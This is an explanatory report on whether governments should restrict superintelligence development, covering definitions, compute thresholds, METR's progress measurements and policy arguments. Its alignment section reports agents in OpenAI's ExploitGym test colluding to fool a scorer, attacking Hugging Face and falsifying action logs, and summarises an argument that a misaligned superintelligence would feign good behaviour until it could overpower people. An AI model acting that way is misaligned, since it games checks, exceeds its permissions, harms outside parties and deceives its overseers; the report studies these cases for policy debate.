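# Should governments restrict the development of superintelligence? The arguments in the United States and China

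## What superintelligence means and what governments could restrict

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including the research that leads to better AI. No known system fits that description in December 2026, but several companies are working towards one, and their pace of progress has drawn legislatures into the question of its development. Around the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in new limits. Officials in both Washington and Beijing have to consider what the other country would do if theirs held back.

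People use the word "superintelligence" for systems of very different ability. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Newsweek that superintelligence surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field", a much higher standard than beating a typical professional. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was talking about a much stronger system when he doubted that people could keep control of one a thousand times smarter than they are. A law that banned only systems like the one Wang described would permit a lot of work that a law based on Zidkia's definition would forbid.

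Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and today's are much better at some tasks than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models usually match or beat skilled humans on coding and optimization tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models with these weaknesses are not superintelligent, though they may help people build superintelligence.

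### The White House's "super intelligence"

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" in American government documents may simply mean artificial intelligence. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, explains that statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording.

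The order defines "super intelligence" using the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. The definition doesn't require a system to outperform anyone, so an email spam filter qualifies. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress.

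So an official sentence about "SI" may have nothing to do with superintelligence. The Department of Energy recently announced awards to advance "super intelligence" for science, and Giella found the term "AI" in half of the 12 projects listed. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides had simply agreed to use Trump's name for AI, so the title doesn't commit either government to discussing superintelligence.

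The confusion over terms could get worse before it eases. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), warns organisations that they may have to manage two vocabularies for the same systems. If Lieu is right, "SI" will also have two meanings, and a bill to restrict it could cover most modern software or almost none, depending on how its drafters define the term.

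### What a limit could attach to

Those who want limits on superintelligence fear that people might be unable to correct or stop such a system, so a law that took effect only once it existed would come too late. Their proposals therefore have to restrict something earlier, usually the computing used to develop a model, the hardware that does the computing, or the research.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to shrink the error. A common rule of thumb gives the total as

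C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That figure is why the hardware matters. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A single chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and does useful work 40% of the time, would need about 9,500 years to train the model in the example. A hundred thousand of them would need five weeks if they were housed together in a data centre, which supplies the fast connections, electricity and cooling they require. Regulators like the idea of counting chips and inspecting data centres because both are physical and expensive, whereas an algorithm can be stored on a memory stick.

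Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, though, because it doesn't account for how efficiently the operations are used. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a threshold that a legislature sets this year will let more capable models through next year.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test better AI systems, makes this problem more pressing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes it as a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces a more capable model. Whether the loop speeds up over time, even with a fixed stock of chips, depends on how strongly each step drives the next. Davidson has become much more confident that better models supply a lot of labour. He is less sure how much labour alone can achieve, because researchers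 need chips to test their ideas.

If a shortage of chips would hold back automated research, whoever controls the chips has some control over that research. Otherwise, models could keep improving even while officials saw no increase in training compute.

### How fast the models are improving

METR has produced two of the most useful measurements of pace, and both are easy to misread.

One is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers estimate how long human experts take over each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures, a method that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. In simplified form:

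P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so the time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for the period since 2023. At the new rate horizons would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little under fourfold at the 196-day rate.

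A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks behind the figure have answers that a computer can check, so the model cannot necessarily take over any 27 hours of somebody's job. Developers train models for such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to detect. The horizon is therefore longest in work that suits this training method. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says the central question is whether the models' abilities carry over to work that is harder to check. The useless evaluations that the models designed for METR are a reason for caution, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well.

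The other measurement covers a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and let METR's staff examine its internal data for eleven weeks between August and October. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that pools benchmark scores. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure uncertain.

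There are several reasons not to rely on the exact number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate describes how quickly scores rise, not how quickly researchers work or how useful the models are outside the laboratory. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but outsiders cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

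Commentators have drawn different conclusions from this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people, less than a year away. Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that runaway progress would follow. Davidson's reading seems safer, because a doubled rate of progress is evidence of what AI labour can add with today's supply of chips, but much weaker evidence of what happens once that labour is plentiful and chips are the scarce input.

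On either reading, lawmakers would struggle to keep up with AI progress. If a statute took two years to draft, pass and bring into force, and progress were twice as fast as before, AI would advance in that time as much as it previously did in four years. METR says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or nearer 3, which would change the four years to 2.6 or six.

### From disclosure to prohibition

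Governments can choose among limits of very different strength. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Limit | What it restricts | Whom it binds | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy about safety plans, test results and accidents | Developers of large models | Training compute or company size above a set level, or an accident |
| Testing before release | Release of a model that no outsider has examined | A developer with a model ready to release | A planned release above a set level of capability |
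| Licensing | Training or release without permission | Developers, and possibly data-centre operators | A plan to train or release a model above a threshold |
| Pacing | The speed of frontier development | The leading developers as a group | Signs that capabilities are outrunning safety work |
| Moratorium | A defined kind of development, until stated conditions hold | Everyone within the jurisdiction | A date in the law, or a model that crosses a set line |
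| International prohibition | Development of superintelligence in any member country | States, which must then bind their own companies and agencies | Entry into force, then any project past the agreed line |

Disclosure leaves a company free to build what it likes, and its value depends on who writes the disclosure. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty and acknowledged that the company might plausibly have passed that factor overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but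 finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A legislator who read only the public version would not have known how close the judgment was.

Testing before release has a different gap, because it misses any model that a company never releases, and the company can still use that model for automated research. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased internal models are counted. In June Trump signed an order under which the government may vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) notes that developers take part voluntarily, but even compulsory testing would miss unreleased models.

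A licence can close that gap if the developer needs it before training starts. Licensing also makes the developer wait for an official's approval, whereas a testing rule usually lets the developer go ahead unless somebody finds a problem.

Pacing is the vaguest item on the list. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, but his call is not binding. To make pacing binding, a legislature would have to set a numerical limit, such as a cap on annual growth in training compute, and decide what evidence would justify changing it.

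A moratorium differs from a prohibition because it is meant to be lifted. It needs conditions for lifting it, such as a demonstrated method of keeping a more capable system under control, and someone with the authority to declare that they have been met. If the conditions can never be met, the moratorium is in effect a ban, as is a licensing requirement if the regulator never grants a licence. Sanders asked for both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but Congress can bind only people within American jurisdiction. An international prohibition would also bind governments, which would have to agree on a measurable limit well short of superintelligence itself.

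### What "unregulated" can mean

Opponents of these limits often say that AI should stay unregulated, and supporters complain that it already is, but the two sides frequently mean different things by "unregulated".

Some people mean that there should be no new law, which would leave a country's existing rules in place, including those about AI. Kratsios came close to this position at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, and in the same speech he pointed to American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Trump had gone further on 14 September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a remark quoted in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026). Under that approach, a president would still be in control, but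 would rely on personal discretion instead of rules.

Others mean that no law should single out AI. General laws would still apply, so a company that defrauds its customers with a chatbot would still commit fraud, and a company whose product injures someone may still have to pay damages. But these laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, so they offer little reassurance to people who worry about a system that no one could switch off by then.

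The most important distinction for superintelligence is between development and use. A country can have detailed rules on the use of AI in hiring, medicine and policing without limiting what a company builds in its own data centre. A developer there could train a superintelligent system without breaking any AI law, and the rules would apply only once someone used it.

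## The case for limiting superintelligence

People who want governments to restrict the development of superintelligence, and not only its use, mostly rely on one argument:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can yet reliably make such a system do what its developers intend.
3. If they get it wrong, the result could be irreversible.
4. Developers cannot hold back alone.
5. Therefore governments should limit development until developers can do it safely.

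None of the premises has to be certain. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 50%, the chance that developers still cannot control it at 50%, and the chance that their failure is then irreversible at 40%. The chance of an irreversible disaster is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

or 10%. A sceptic who halves each of the three figures arrives at 1.25%. Two people can therefore disagree fairly mildly about every premise and still be far apart on whether to ban the technology.

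### How soon it could come

The case for the first premise comes largely from people inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled at Anthropic supports his claim that progress has sped up, though not that the change is drastic. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed it. These insiders have seen models that the public has not, though many of them presumably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

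*Import AI 467*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a test that provides evidence on the other side. Researchers at Princeton and several other institutions gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the papers' authors to review the results as conference submissions. The authors rejected both, one of them strongly. The agent handled the engineering, but it committed early to a narrow line of research and had trouble changing course when that proved unpromising.

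Two papers are a tiny sample, the markers had their own answers to the same questions in mind, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the weakness still matters because fully automated AI research would need a system that can recognize promising experiments. Clark also reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, but people had chosen those problems. If AI systems are slow to develop research judgment, superintelligence could be a long way off. But the premise is only that it may come soon, and nobody has evidence strong enough to rule that out.

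### Making it do what people intend

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. This is difficult partly because developers shape a model's goals through training rather than programming them in directly. They reward the model for outputs that score well, but the score only roughly measures what they want. The model may learn ways to score well without doing what they intended.

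An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of the second outcome. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) can exploit known software flaws. It intended each agent to work in isolation, and it accidentally gave many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to fool the automated scorer. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

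The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers. According to their recorded reasoning, they carried on because they expected that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked an outside company to get round a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Some looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contain a successful, small-scale falsification.

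Agents sometimes pursue a high score in ways their developers did not approve, and some try to hide it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The July case was therefore not isolated, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents complete as asked.

METR's account has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report, though METR believes nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it points out.

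A larger problem is that the incident doesn't settle what a superintelligence would do. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, not to gain lasting power. Some researchers think even the word "rogue" makes the agents sound too human, since they were working on a goal that people had set, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Solvable tasks and proper isolation might have prevented the incident. A superintelligence would be trained differently and might understand its developers' intentions much better than these agents did. It might also be much better at concealment, in which case passing a safety test would be weak evidence that it was safe.

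Amodei argues that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. One incident is weak evidence for that forecast. But he has a point that the damage was small because the agents happened to pursue a small goal, which nobody had designed as a safeguard.

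AI researchers provide better support for the second premise. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct. Hubinger thinks the company is making an honest effort but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on course to find one.

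His chief executive is more hopeful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says developers can make the risks very small if they train models carefully, look inside them to see what they are doing, and hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Both seem right. Success with today's models is some evidence for the methods. But the methods depend on people being able to check a model's work, and a superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything, probably including checking its work.

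### Why a failure might be permanent

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would have no such chance with superintelligence. They think disaster is close to certain, while the argument above requires only that it be possible.

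Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument by comparing modern AI development to growing something rather than designing it. Nobody can determine a trained model's goals by examining its billions of parameters. They expect those goals to resemble the training target only loosely. Similarly, natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

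Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence with strange goals would therefore have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to overpower people. It could kill them without hating them, simply by putting the planet to another use. People would not survive the first serious failure to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will kill everyone, and they want an international treaty to stop it from being built.

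Even if training produces imperfect goals, those goals may not be lethal. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and the misbehaviour in July looked more like cheating in an exam than an attempt to take over the world. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker systems should fail first, in ways that people survive and learn from. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from systems too weak to overpower humanity may not apply to one that could. It is hard to see how anyone could test this safely, which is a reason both to doubt their confidence and to take the third premise seriously.

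Estimates of the danger vary widely. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

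These estimates show that many people who know the technology well share the fear. They are not measurements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to go into alignment research.

A small probability can be enough to justify delay, but delay has costs of its own. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Counting only people alive now, a delay of one year saves more lives than it costs if

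r × N > L

where r is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of extinction, N is the world's population, and L is the number of people who die in that year whom superintelligence would have saved. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved half of them, L is 30 million, and with 8.2 billion people alive r has to exceed about 0.37 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could easily believe that a well-used year would achieve that. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could not, because even removing the risk entirely would fall short.

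### Why companies don't simply stop

According to Stanciuc, Coxon complained that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not accuse the companies of faking their safety work. Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic and has also left, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

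A company that pauses bears the full loss of customers, staff and investors, while everyone shares any reduction in risk. The risk may not fall at all if a less careful rival takes the lead. So each company can have good reasons to continue even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. The employees who signed the July statement apply the same reasoning to countries.

Companies can hold back a little, however. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't think companies need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting.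 According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case before any large reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable.

Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, a figure Parekh takes from Reuters. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait by itself, which is roughly what one would expect from the fourth premise. An agreement among the companies to slow down together could break antitrust law, and Amodei has suggested that the government issue waivers.

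Some critics distrust calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share and investors' money invites the worst outcomes, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei called for a slowdown. An executive may sincerely fear a technology and still favour rules that benefit the leading company. Karpf's suspicion is a good reason for governments to set the pace, provided they don't let the leading companies draft the rules.

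### A ban or a slower pace

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to decide what kind of limit follows from them. The best-known demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want governments to forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project.

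Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the statement's early signatories, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, soon reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

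The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anybody had built it, relying on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Opponents can fairly say that the ban might turn out to be permanent. Supporters can reply that regulators already demand a convincing safety case for a nuclear reactor before anyone switches it on.

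Calls from inside the industry are weaker. In his 12 September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He explained that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November he called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development in general.

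Altman replied to the first essay on the day it appeared. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed with Amodei and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." In a longer post a day or two later, Altman accepted that pacing would mean going slower than OpenAI otherwise could, and said it would be worth it. He too distinguished pacing from stopping.

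The employees' July statement was more cautious than either man's position. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Someone could sign it while believing nobody should slow down yet.

| Who | What they ask for | Pacing or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | A worldwide halt under a treaty | Ban |
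| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Ban, with conditions for lifting it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | Preparation for pacing |
| Coxon, September 2026 | That companies should not make this decision alone | Neither in particular |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, coordination between countries | Pacing |
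| Altman, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, safety cases and shared standards | Pacing |

Hubinger is not in the table because he estimated the risk but did not propose a policy. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders agreed with Coxon's warning and promised a bill for his pause and ban.

The two camps disagree mainly about what researchers would do with extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Those who think such lessons will not carry over to a superintelligence believe that slowing down only postpones the disaster. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies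 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes to slow down when he ought to stop the car.

Häggström also finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can continue its research during each wait with people and older models. If Amodei is right about the value of time, the law he proposes might provide a useful amount of it, but his company's voluntary version would not.

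A slowdown alone is hard to reconcile with what Hubinger wrote. A company with no plan for aligning superintelligence cannot know that one or two more years will produce one, so a slowdown needs a point at which development stops if there is still no plan. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Under that rule, the company decides for itself whether to stop, and the burden of proof falls on those who think the danger is real, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* puts that burden on developers.

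### Concentrated power and public consent

Two other arguments for limits would stand even if alignment worked perfectly. One of them would get stronger.

A perfectly obedient superintelligence could concentrate power in its owner's hands. Rulers and executives now depend on soldiers, officials and employees who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Whoever controlled enough capable AI systems would depend on such people much less. In an essay in January, Amodei described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Quartz summarises his worry as power growing faster than institutions. Altman lists two catastrophic dangers, loss of control and the concentration of power. He fears that a person or company could use extraordinarily powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else, and he does not want any single laboratory or country to build up outsized power.

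Limits can also concentrate power. A licence that only three companies could afford would protect those three from competition, and a ban that exempted government projects would leave the technology to the state, which already controls the army. The argument about concentrated power therefore supports a prohibition that also binds governments, or development monitored by many independent parties, but not a secret national programme, even a safe one.

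The argument from consent is that a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. When it announced its statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that technology companies were pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Its polling found that 64% of respondents agreed with the statement's demand and 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The institute campaigns for a ban, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. They might answer differently if the question mentioned that superintelligence could cure an illness they had. But a gap of 59 points is too wide for the wording alone to explain.

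Nobody asked the public before building the internet either, and requiring majority support for every new technology would have blocked some good ones. Supporters of the argument must either say that a risk of extinction is different in kind, which depends again on the third premise, or make the weaker claim that elected governments should decide. The elected US president has dismissed the idea of pacing as a "sick conspiracy", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. People in other countries would share the risk but had no vote in his election.

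## The case for adding no new limits

A few hours before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September 2026, Trump wrote on social media that they would discuss "super intelligence" at length, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said that China's position was the same and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, and Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) both quote these words.

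It isn't clear what Trump meant by "it". If he meant the technology, he was asking for a freeze, which would contradict nearly everything else he has said about AI. He may have meant the competition, since ten days earlier he had boasted that America was leading China and would stay ahead. But his remark about the Justice Department makes most sense if he meant that Congress should leave the law alone and prosecutors should deal with anyone who breaks it. Reporters mostly took it that way. In Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), the Associated Press understood him to mean that the American legal system would keep AI in check. In *'Under human control'* (2026), the Business Times took the post as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails, and contrasted it with Xi's remark that day that AI should always stay under human control.

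Trump had made much the same case on 14 September. He said in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026), and he claimed that the industry is already regulated (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also warned the industry's critics, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

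These posts contain two serious arguments, that existing powers are sufficient and that the downsides of new limits would be too great, but other people have made both more carefully.

### Who opposes what

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, comes closest to opposing every new rule. He objects even to voluntary standards run by the industry. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warns that a self-regulatory body could start out voluntary and become compulsory.

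Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks as a senior White House adviser on AI until this summer, disagrees with him about self-regulation. On the podcast *Law, disrupted*, Krishnan ruled out a licensing regime and any approval process that takes months and a lot of lawyers. But he wants companies to give the government early access to the few models with advanced hacking abilities, and he praised a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry self-regulator. Krishnan compared it to the film industry's rating system, while Sacks compared such a body to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Film ratings have stayed voluntary since 1968, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join FINRA, so there is some precedent for both men's views.

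Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes superintelligence more seriously than either of them. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he argued against a ban on superintelligence that would last until there is scientific consensus and public support. He isn't against all governance, though. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Ball prefers layered technical defences and private governance to heavy-handed regulation.

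The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularise the fear of superintelligence with a 2014 book. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now calculates that long delays would usually do the people alive today more harm than good. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he favours being ready for a short pause at the end of development.

An argument against a licensing agency may therefore not apply to a ban, and some of the best arguments against a ban are compatible with a good deal of regulation.

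### Is existing law enough?

General laws on crime and negligence already cover AI companies and their customers, and they help prevent harm as well as punish it. Police can arrest conspirators before an attack, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Relying on liability also means officials don't have to guess which designs are dangerous. The company can choose the precautions, since it knows its model best.

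This works well for ordinary accidents, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Suppose a company of that size runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

but the most it can expect to pay is

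0.01 × $965 billion = $9.65 billion

If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk, society would gain five times what it cost, but the threat of lawsuits would not make the company buy it. Insurance wouldn't solve this, because no insurer could cover $10 trillion either. If the harm is human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Executives would still be afraid of dying, but they already are and, as Coxon complained, they carry on.

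Ball acknowledges that liability is not enough for every danger. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he mocked the idea of relying on a terrorist's liability for starting a pandemic: "I look forward to suing them. Like, sue Al-Qaeda." He thinks AI companies have a responsibility to mitigate some well-known dangers themselves.

Another weakness of criminal law is that most serious offences require somebody to have acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody at OpenAI intended the July attack on Hugging Face, and prosecutors cannot imprison the agents involved.

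Trump's better reply is that his government can step in before anything goes wrong, as it did with Anthropic. The Associated Press mentions a temporary ban on one of the company's more advanced models. But Krishnan says that Anthropic itself told the administration about its powerful hacking model, perhaps a week or two before announcing the project built around it, and that the government felt caught by surprise. A president can act only against dangers he knows about, and officials who rely on such warnings may never hear of a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own research.

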